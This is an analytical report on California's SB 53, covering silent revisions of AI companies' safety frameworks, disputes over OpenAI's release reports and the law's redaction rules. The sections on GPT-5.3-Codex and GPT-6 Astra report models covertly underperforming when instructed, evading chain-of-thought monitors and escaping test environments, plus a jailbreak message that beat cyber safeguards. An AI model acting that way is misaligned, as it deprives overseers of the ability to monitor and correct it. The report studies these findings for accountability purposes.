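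The changes vary a lot in importance. In its beta framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, such as a doubling, compared with 2020 to 2024. It dropped the example and the dates, and described its thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. Meta disclosed its most consequential change much more clearly. Its changelog shows that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This ended Meta's rule against releasing such models, which commentators were still describing in November 2025.

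Zhu also found that 75% of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies added 173 new commitments as well, and if these are included, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but leaving these out only lowers the 75% to 70%.

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but described the weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and suggests that changelog writers may be more enthusiastic about the new parts.

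There is no sign that SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions published before 2026 and 67% for the five published since. But this comparison barely tests the law, because one of the five is Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is not its SB 53 framework, and another belongs to Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover. The law also requires companies to justify changes, which gives them little reason to list them.

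### How firm the figures are

The main weakness of *Silent Revision* is that its author, Zhu, was the only human coder. Zhu also designed the rules, had a hypothesis about the answer and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and most of the later checks, which is an awkward choice because Anthropic has more versions in the collection than any other company. However, Anthropic's strict rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average and don't suggest favouritism.

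Two more Claude models independently coded a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, with alpha above 0.9. On whether the company had announced the change, alpha was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

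Nearly all of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, the distinction the strict rate depends on. Yet the models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so the result doesn't depend heavily on who did the coding. The lenient rate has been less stable, falling from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many changes from silent to partly announced. The finding that accounts don't clearly identify most changes is safer than either percentage.

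The rates also depend on whether changes are counted by commitment or by section, because a company that rewrites one section may alter ten commitments and mention the section once. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Zhu also has no comparable figures for other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is high. A silent change does not necessarily breach SB 53, because the statute's materiality test applies to the modification to the framework, while Zhu applies it to each commitment.

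### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the largest revision in the study, with 86 material changes. It is also the only revision since May 2025 for which Anthropic published no redline. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log", but the changelog entry for version 3.0 lists no individual changes and links to a blog post for a summary.

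The post justifies the change thoroughly. Anthropic explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. If SB 53 had applied to this policy, the post would almost certainly have met the duty to justify the change.

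By Zhu's count, the post announced 28 of the 86 changes, partly announced 31, and did not mention the other 27. In one of the unmentioned changes, Anthropic dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline. The post also does not mention that Anthropic removed its plans for security audits, or that similar but looser wording now appears in its compliance framework.

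Even some of the announced changes are hard to find in the post. Version 2.2 listed deleting model weights among the steps Anthropic would take in certain cases, and version 3.0 does not. Zhu first coded this change as partly announced and later as announced, because the post describes a general retreat from unilateral commitments. But the post never mentions deleting weights, so the strict rate may be too favorable to Anthropic.

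Williams and Freund compared the two texts independently in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post published by the research organisation GovAI. The first change they describe is that Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause development if it cannot keep risk acceptable. The company's announcement does not use the word "pause". Williams and Freund also note that protection of model weights against state-level attackers has moved from Anthropic's commitments to its recommendations for the industry. The policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and their removal was not explained. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both, so Anthropic has to deal with them in its compliance framework instead.

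Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite, mostly because of the pause, but became more positive as they studied the text and did not conclude that it was bad. The old commitment had always contained an escape clause in case competitors did not match it, Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and they thought it better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow. Under Zhu's method, 93% of the changed commitments in this revision count as weakenings. This measures how firmly the text binds Anthropic, and a less binding policy can still be more honest.

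Anthropic goes beyond the statute in its SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, by promising a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The changelog in the July 2026 version lists four versions since December 2025, but when Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier ones were no longer on the portal that hosts the framework.

Outsiders can therefore read Anthropic's description of its changes but have no official earlier text to check it against. The March 2026 entry records revised risk tiers in all four of the framework's risk categories, "to better align with our evolving threat models", but readers can't tell from that whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Anthropic does keep old versions of its voluntary policy online, with links to redlines, but it does not offer that policy as its answer to SB 53.

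### xAI's revision of June 2026

On 30 December 2025, xAI issued a framework that it said complies with SB 53 (xAI, 2025). Under this framework, xAI could release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. MASK compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI said it planned to set more thresholds of this kind.

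The version of xAI's framework dated 30 June (xAI, 2026) no longer gives numerical risk criteria. It says the company applies "risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, with a margin of security. The December version named the public tests xAI used for dangerous biological knowledge, but the June version says only that xAI "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". It also no longer lists the specific steps towards a biological weapon that xAI's filters were meant to block.

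Some commitments became stronger. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, has added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, and includes state-sponsored attackers among the threats its security is meant to address. Zhu counted 24 weakened commitments, 10 strengthened and 10 new.

The old thresholds were lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would have passed. But MASK is public, so an outsider with access to the model could have run it and checked whether xAI was meeting its commitment. Nobody outside the company can do that with the new criteria, so the revision made it harder for the public to compare xAI with other developers on this one commitment.

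Zhu found no changelog, post or statement about the June revision, and xAI does not appear to have published a justification anywhere else. Much of the new vocabulary comes from the EU's Code of Practice, which the framework cites, so xAI may have been adapting the document to European rules.

If xAI is a large frontier developer, as its December framework implies, and the change was material, SB 53 required it to publish a justification by 30 July. Removing every numerical threshold was very likely material, because thresholds are one of the ten matters a framework must cover. The June text's general statement that xAI's approach may change as it gains experience does not explain this change, though xAI might cite it because the statute sets no minimum for a justification. The law also requires companies to publish the justification "clearly and conspicuously", so one that nobody can find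 would be unlikely to comply.

xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 launched on 12 August, a month after the previous flagship. The company therefore released two flagship models within about six weeks of dropping its numerical conditions for release.

### Would a list of changes help?

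Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The list would supplement the justification, which explains why a framework changed. Zhu argues that a redline would satisfy this duty mechanically.

The evidence for redlines comes from a small Anthropic revision, version 3.0 to 3.1, which Zhu traced in full. Anthropic described the revision as two clarifications that did not significantly alter the substance, plus smaller style edits. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, and four were weakenings. The redline marked all five, but on the strict reading, two were not identifiable from the written summaries. One of those two affected which models used only inside the company must appear in a risk report, a subject outsiders have few other ways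 to follow.

An earlier case shows that a redline is useful but easy to overlook. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level before building models at the current one. It disclosed this in the policy's changelog, but the summary on its website mentioned only the new, more general commitment that replaced the promise. Two months later Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Obsolete later updated the article to say that a redline linked from Anthropic's website did discuss the change.

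But a redline marks a corrected comma in the same way as a deleted safeguard, and it doesn't show whether an edit makes a commitment stricter. Anthropic published nothing that states whether two of the five changes in version 3.1 tightened or loosened its commitments. A redline of version 3.0 would probably have marked almost every line. When a commitment moves to another document, a redline of the original shows only that it was removed. Zhu found eight such moves, six of them unannounced.

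A written list of changes could address these problems, but the company would write it, and a company that described a vaguer threshold as "sharpened" could do the same in the list. There is also little evidence that longer lists help. Across eight revisions, accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates, but the relationship nearly vanishes when the number of items is measured relative to the number of changes. Microsoft and OpenAI each published one item for every 3.5 material changes, but their strict rates were 86% and 57%, respectively. The content of the items probably matters more than their number.

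Companies could also object that having to label their own changes as weakenings would discourage them from fixing bad rules. Anthropic's 2024 decision to test every six months instead of every three would have been listed as a weakening, although the company had reasons for it. The objection is fair if the list gives no reasons, but SB 53 already requires a justification, which could appear beside each change. A list would also give the Attorney General specific claims to check. Omitting a major change might violate the law's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

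A simpler rule would require companies to keep every dated version online. Zhu had to take fourteen documents from the Internet Archive and could not obtain the three withdrawn versions of Anthropic's compliance framework. Anyone with both versions of a framework can produce a redline in seconds, and Zhu's study shows that language models can do much of the work of tracing commitments from one version to the next. The EU's AI Office receives a copy of the framework, but SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, so California relies on whatever the company leaves on its website.

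Dated copies would also reveal revisions that a company never acknowledges. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in early 2025 Meta removed the words "match or" from its framework's statement of scope and kept the label "version 1.1". The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, but now covered only models that exceed them.

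## Release reports: the dispute over three OpenAI models

A release report covers one model, so readers can use it to check whether the company did what it promised in its safety framework, which describes how it treats its models in general. In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, checked three OpenAI models this way: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. It accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with all three. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

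### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer must give seven plain facts in its release report. Large ones must add four summaries.

| Item | Who publishes it | Can outsiders compare it across companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | All | Yes |
| A way for a person to contact the developer | All | Yes, though only a test shows whether anyone answers |
| Release date | All | Yes |
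| Languages supported | All | Partly; the law doesn't define "supported" |
| Types of output | All | Yes |
| Intended uses | All | Partly; each company uses its own wording |
| General restrictions on use | All | Partly, for the same reason |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework | Large developers | Seldom; each framework calls for different ones |
| Results of those assessments | Large developers | Seldom; tests and thresholds differ |
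| Extent of third-party involvement | Large developers | Partly; names and hours can be compared |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Large developers | No; they depend on what each company promised |

Outsiders learn almost nothing about safety from the facts they can compare most easily. They learn more from the summaries, but a large developer only has to summarise assessments that it carried out under its own framework. A company that commits to little in its framework therefore has little to report. The law encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but doesn't require them.

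SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly for development or testing does not count. A model that fails its safety tests may therefore never have a release report. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the planned release of a new Astra model in September 2026 because it fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish any test results for that model.

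Companies also decide, in their own frameworks, when a modified model needs a new report. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives an example from Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model since the update. If so, people used a new frontier model for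 seven days with only its predecessor's evaluation available.

### Comparing test results

Companies often use similar tests, but their scores may not be comparable even on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 55.8% on a set of virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. SecureBio tested a pre-release version on what appears to be the same set and got 57.8% after excluding the questions the model refused. All three figures are defensible, so a rival's single percentage would be hard to compare with them unless the rival explained how it treated refusals.

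OpenAI's cards are hard to compare with each other. In February, OpenAI judged GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability on capture-the-flag challenges (puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string), on CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, and on simulated networks. By September it had replaced CVE-Bench and its internal capture-the-flag set with harder tests, including ExploitBench, because the earlier tests no longer separated strong models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, though OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because the model had seen some of the old vulnerabilities during training. The change was reasonable, but readers cannot use the two cards to measure how far the company's models advanced in seven months. OpenAI cautions that scores in earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest results.

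Numbers are most useful to outsiders when the company has also published a threshold for them. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on the honesty test MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Because the threshold was public, anyone could see the conflict and judge xAI's explanation that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model.

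The summary of third-party involvement is the easiest of the four to compare, because a reader can ask who tested the model, for how long and with what access. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI named four outside testers: the security laboratory Irregular, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. In about ten hours, the UK institute found a single message that defeated the safeguards. The message worked on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts allowed per request. For Astra, OpenAI reported that the institute had limited testing time and could not complete its tests of how well overseers can monitor the model when it uses tools.

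Outsiders can check a developer's summary of outside testing if the tester also publishes its results. The success rates in Irregular's *Model Evaluation* match those in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex: 86% on network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 53% on evading detection. But Irregular also judged the model "materially similar" to its two predecessors, which the card left out. OpenAI described its own simulated-network results as a clear step up. The tests were different, so both could be right.

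### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework defines a High model as one that removes the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It applied the rating because it couldn't rule the ability out after the model passed the warning level on all three cyber tests, including one in which it passed 12 of 15 simulated-network scenarios.

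Under the Preparedness Framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs strong security controls and, before external release, safeguards against misuse. It also needs safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put these misalignment safeguards in place.

The two sides largely agree on what OpenAI had done. It had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. A Safeguards Report sets out the company's evidence that its protections work. OpenAI did not argue that internal use was too small to count.

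OpenAI argued that the rule didn't apply. It wrote in a note in the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said the safeguards were meant for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a spokesperson said proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

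Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, appears in the framework's table in the column on the risks of a High model, in a sentence about models that could bypass the company's controls. In the separate column on required safeguards, OpenAI states only that large-scale internal deployment requires protection against misalignment.

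OpenAI can reasonably answer that safeguards exist to reduce the risk listed beside them, so they are unnecessary if that risk requires autonomy and the model has none. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's post on the forum LessWrong from before the dispute, lists the misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualifies this with "probably".

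OpenAI's reading is also harder to accept because the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that can show a model is safe from misalignment. That argument therefore belongs in a Safeguards Report, with a measure of how strong the evidence is and a review by the company's Safety Advisory Group. On OpenAI's reading, the same argument removes the need for the report. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, although the framework calls its list of safeguards "guidelines" and its examples illustrative.

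Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence for a lack of autonomy was thin. The company wrote that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Some of the evidence supported it. Irregular found that the model completed none of its multi-stage attack scenarios and could not keep its reasoning coherent from stage to stage. Other evidence in the same system card pointed the other way:

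- OpenAI wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- Apollo Research gave it 0.88 out of 1 for ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and noted that such gains could weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do.

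Apollo's tasks were short and set in a simple simulation, and Apollo found little tendency to deceive. Still, OpenAI made the kind of argument that Apollo warned about. OpenAI also applied two different standards to uncertainty. It gave the model a High cyber rating because it couldn't rule out the capability, but withheld the safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy. Had it applied the first standard to autonomy, it would probably have had to treat the model as autonomous.

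### What happened to the disputed rule

OpenAI wrote in February that it would make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. It has not yet done so, but it has since applied its own reading. OpenAI wrote in the Astra system card that the framework required safeguards for internal deployment because of Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". This treats autonomy as a condition of the rule, although critics could not find that condition there.

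OpenAI described this as a clarification. If it was a material modification, the law's 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying it passed in early March. That would make it an unusual kind of silent change, because OpenAI disclosed it in a single model's card but left the framework as it was.

The question came up again after GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for a later general-purpose model with High cyber safeguards, again has a section on misalignment and internal deployment. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguard.

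By September, in addition to the monitoring and alerts it had announced in August, OpenAI had encrypted saved copies of Astra, required the model to pass an alignment test before internal use, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would be hard to repeat for Astra, whichever reading of the rule is right.

But Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity, and at that level the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework also says OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level, but the current text is still the April 2025 version. OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards and described them in the card and in blog posts. Readers have to judge from those documents whether the company ever specified the standard, and what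 it was.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The later allegations are based on the Frontier Governance Framework, which has been OpenAI's SB 53 document since May 2026 and covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported on 14 September that the Midas Project found no risk tiers and no assessment of loss of control in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview of June, the full GPT-5.6 of July or GPT-6 Astra.

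OpenAI repeated that it was confident in its compliance. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the governance framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

For two of the categories, cyber and biological capabilities, the missing tiers are mostly a matter of labels. The Astra card discusses both at length and rates each, and the ratings' definitions also appear in the governance framework.

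| Category in the governance framework | Tiers defined there | Published for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Rated Critical, a definition that matches Tier 3 |
| Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | Three | Rated High for biological and chemical, a definition that matches Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Tests of alignment and monitoring, but no tier |

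OpenAI could have printed the matching tiers in one line, but a court might see the omission as trivial.

Harmful manipulation is an even weaker ground for complaint. OpenAI's governance framework has no tiers for manipulation, although the Midas Project's criticism, as Forlini describes it, assumes that OpenAI promised a tier from one to three in every category. OpenAI wrote in the framework that its approach to manipulation was still exploratory and that monitoring after release might address these risks better than testing beforehand. Manipulation is also outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the law does not require a release report to summarize it.

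The allegation about loss of control is the serious one, because SB 53 counts loss of control as a catastrophic risk and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for it. The framework's closest category, AI self-improvement, measures how much a model speeds up research, and OpenAI rated Astra below High in it. A model could be mediocre at research and still be good at escaping oversight, so a self-improvement rating can't substitute for a rating on loss of control.

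In its governance framework, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and warns that the tiers for loss of control may change substantially. OpenAI can fairly cite this wording to defend not assigning a tier. The wording doesn't explain the absence of any assessment, because OpenAI states without qualification in the same section that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. In the section on accepting risk, OpenAI adds that it reviews the tiers for each category before deciding.

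The Astra card does report evidence that bears on loss of control, often frankly. One condition for Tier 2 is that a model can evade monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

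Other results were more reassuring. When researchers instructed Astra to misbehave, monitors that could also see its actions caught every attack on a decoy system and, in another test, every escape from its restricted environment. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

An outsider could use these results to argue for Tier 1 or Tier 2. If OpenAI had assigned a tier, readers could have seen how it weighed the results and compared the tier with the next model's. The safeguards might not have changed. Forlini writes that each tier carries its own mitigations, but the governance framework ties mitigations to a model's capability and deployment in general terms, with no fixed set for each tier.

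### The duty to comply

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with no exception for good faith, so a company that sincerely misread its own rule could still have violated the law.

The GPT-5.3-Codex case first raises the question of which framework applied. In February, OpenAI had not yet published its governance framework, so the Preparedness Framework seems to have been the only public document that could meet the requirement. The replies Nolan quotes include no denial that it was binding and no claim that GPT-5.3-Codex fell below the law's compute threshold, a claim outsiders could not have checked.

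If the Preparedness Framework was binding, the case depends on whether a company must follow the words of its framework or what it meant by them. The words should probably count for more. The law makes companies publish frameworks so that others can hold them to the contents, and outsiders can't see what a company intended. Following intentions would also reward companies for finding ambiguities after a model was ready. But a strict reading would give companies another reason to write vaguely, and OpenAI did at least disclose its interpretation on the day of release.

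OpenAI's September reply creates a different problem for the company. If the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its compliance, the promises in it look binding, including those on misalignment safeguards and Critical models. If only the governance framework is binding, ratings under the Preparedness Framework don't show that OpenAI did what the governance framework describes. The governance framework supports parts of both positions, since OpenAI calls it "our Frontier AI Framework" for California but also writes that the two documents "together" describe its practices.

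Whether OpenAI broke the duty over loss of control depends on what it did internally. If it assessed the risk under its governance framework, SB 53 required it to summarise the assessment and results in the release report. If it made no assessment, it had nothing to summarise but may not have complied with its own framework. OpenAI's best answer would be that the alignment and monitoring sections of the system card are the assessment, under different headings. That would largely satisfy the law, which requires summaries but doesn't prescribe headings. OpenAI did not make this argument in the replies Forlini reports.

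According to the governance framework, OpenAI documents the results of its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which the framework equates with California's transparency report, and "also" publishes details in system cards. That wording suggests that the report and the system card are separate documents. If the report contains the tiers and OpenAI has not published it, the company must rely on the system card to meet SB 53, so the card has to contain the required summaries.

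### The false-statement rule

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about implementing or complying with their frameworks. Unlike the duty to comply, the ban on false or misleading statements has an exception for those "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless claim is not protected.

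The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex may contain a misleading statement. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later, in the note on misalignment, OpenAI disclosed that its framework could be read as requiring safeguards it had not applied. Someone who read only the introduction could easily have been misled. But a company trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to publish the qualification in the same document, and the framework's risk column gave OpenAI some basis for reading it differently. A false-statement claim over this card looks weaker than a claim that OpenAI did not comply with its framework.

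For Astra the order may be reversed. OpenAI's statements that it estimates loss-of-control risk and is confident in its compliance would be reasonable if its files contain an assessment, but much harder to defend if they don't, because the company would know that. However, a statement of confidence is an opinion, and OpenAI could argue that it honestly considered the Preparedness Framework sufficient.

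### Assessments that outsiders cannot see

The Midas Project needed only public documents to compare OpenAI's promises with its reports and look for promises that had no matching report. Anyone can repeat the comparison, which makes it one of the clearest successes so far of the law's public channels. It worked partly because OpenAI had written specific promises and long system cards.

The same method cannot show why a report is missing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees reports on capabilities and safeguards that the public does not. OpenAI calls the cyber safeguards section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card a "public summary" of a more detailed internal report. Employees can request a summary of test results and the group's recommendations, subject to limits for sensitive information, but outsiders have no equivalent right. Outsiders also cannot check Google's claim that it ran additional evaluations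 of Deep Think, because Google did not publish them.

Gallagher notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a model ships. After release, the Attorney General can investigate, but the office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public could not tell whether anyone with the power to demand OpenAI's files had done so.

SB 53 requires a company that redacts part of a release report to describe the redaction, justify it and keep the original text for five years. These rules arguably don't apply if the company never mentions an assessment, because it has redacted nothing, so readers get no notice that something is missing.

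## Redactions for trade secrets and security

Section 22757.12(f) of SB 53 lets a frontier developer redact text from the documents it has to publish. The redaction must be "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another federal or state law.

SB 53 does not let a developer redact information merely because it is embarrassing or because a contract requires secrecy. Martinez (2025), in a law review note on SB 53, points out that developers often license material from other companies under non-disclosure agreements. Such an agreement is not a law, and the section protects only the developer's own trade secrets. On a literal reading, a developer could not redact a supplier's secret merely because it had promised to keep it, though a court might be more lenient. However, SB 53 does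 not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

A developer that redacts must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years. The description only has to be as detailed as the reason for the redaction allows. That limit makes sense, since a note mentioning an unpatched flaw in a login system would tell an attacker where to look. But the section sets no minimum level of detail. A developer could remove a whole page and write only "redacted for public safety", and in an extreme case it might argue that even marking the gap would reveal too much.

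The developer initially decides which redactions are necessary. SB 53 doesn't define "necessary", require prior approval or make the developer file the full text with the state. The Attorney General can later sue a large frontier developer for publishing a document that doesn't comply, and a court would then decide whether the redaction was necessary. But the Attorney General would first need some reason to suspect the redaction was improper, and only the company has the redacted text. The company may discard that text after five years, even if the model is still in use.

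### What counts as a trade secret

SB 53 does not define a trade secret, so a court would probably use the general state-law definition in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The information must derive "independent economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known", either to the public or to others who could profit from it. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Justia's *CACI No. 4402. "Trade Secret" Defined* (2007), the model instruction for California juries, has jurors decide whether the information was secret, whether it had value because it was secret, and whether the owner took reasonable care to protect it.

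A capability threshold is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company defines its thresholds, and a rival gains little from knowing, for example, that another company adds safeguards once a model triples a novice's success rate. The test questions used to check whether a model has reached the threshold are more likely to qualify, because they cost money to write and lose their value if they leak into training data.

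Evaluation results are harder to classify. A company might say that a poor score has value as a secret because competitors would quote it to customers, and the definition does cover information that is valuable because it is kept from people who could profit from its disclosure. California also dropped the requirement that a trade secret not be readily ascertainable, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Anything but Uniform* (2015), a law firm's comparison of state rules. A score therefore does not lose protection in California merely because a rival could repeat the test on the released model, whereas in Alabama information that anyone could derive from public sources is not a trade secret.

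Hiding a poor headline score mostly spares a developer embarrassment, and a court might not accept that as the independent economic value a trade secret requires. A developer has a stronger claim to redact a breakdown showing which training method raised the score, or a result for an unreleased model.

A security measure can be highly sensitive without being a trade secret. Proskauer's *People v. Laiwala* (2004) describes a case in which a California jury convicted an engineer of stealing trade secrets, including the "master key" to a DVD copy-protection system. The Court of Appeal reversed the conviction because the prosecution had not shown that the key had independent economic value from being secret. That requirement matters less under SB 53, because a developer can also redact information on cybersecurity grounds. A monitoring tool that rivals would pay for might qualify on both grounds.

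### Leaving out instead of blacking out

A developer seldom needs any of these grounds for redaction, because a release report only has to contain summaries. A developer that redacts text must explain the redaction and keep the full text, but neither duty applies to details it leaves out of a summary.

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives 40 volunteers with basic biology training two days to plan the production of a toxin and lets half of them use its new model. The developer's framework sets the threshold at a threefold increase in the success rate.

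| Version | What the public reads |
|---|---|
| Full text | "With the model, 11 of 20 volunteers wrote a workable plan for producing toxin A. Without it, 5 of 20 did. The model helped most with step B. Our threshold is a threefold increase." |
| Redacted text | "With the model, 11 of 20 volunteers wrote a workable plan for producing [redacted]. Without it, 5 of 20 did. The model helped most with [redacted]. Our threshold is a threefold increase. We removed the names of a toxin and a production step for public safety." |
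| Summary | "We tested whether the model helps novices plan the production of toxins. It remained below our threshold." |

Readers of the redacted version can work out that the model raised the success rate from 25% to 55%, a factor of 2.2. It would have reached the threshold if four more volunteers had succeeded. A rival whose threshold was a doubling would have had to act on the same result. The summary is true and seems to meet the statute's wording, but readers can't learn any of this from it.

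The ban on materially misleading statements limits what a summary can leave out. A summary that reported four reassuring tests and omitted a fifth that went badly could violate the ban, but one that merely lacked detail probably wouldn't. Readers of OpenAI's public summary of its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, know that a longer internal report exists but not what it adds.

### Redactions published since January 2026

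Anthropic's risk reports contain marked redactions, but none have been found in any document that a company presents as its SB 53 framework or release report. Anthropic publishes the risk reports under its voluntary policy, so section 22757.12(f) may not govern their redactions, but the reports are the best available evidence of how a developer explains what it redacts.

Anthropic's February *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has five redactions, each with a footnote giving a short reason. Four cite intellectual property and one cites public safety. Anthropic explains in the introduction that it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The commercial ground is wider than SB 53's trade-secret ground because it lets the company weigh its own interest against the public's.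 Under the statute, a trade-secret redaction must be necessary to protect the secret.

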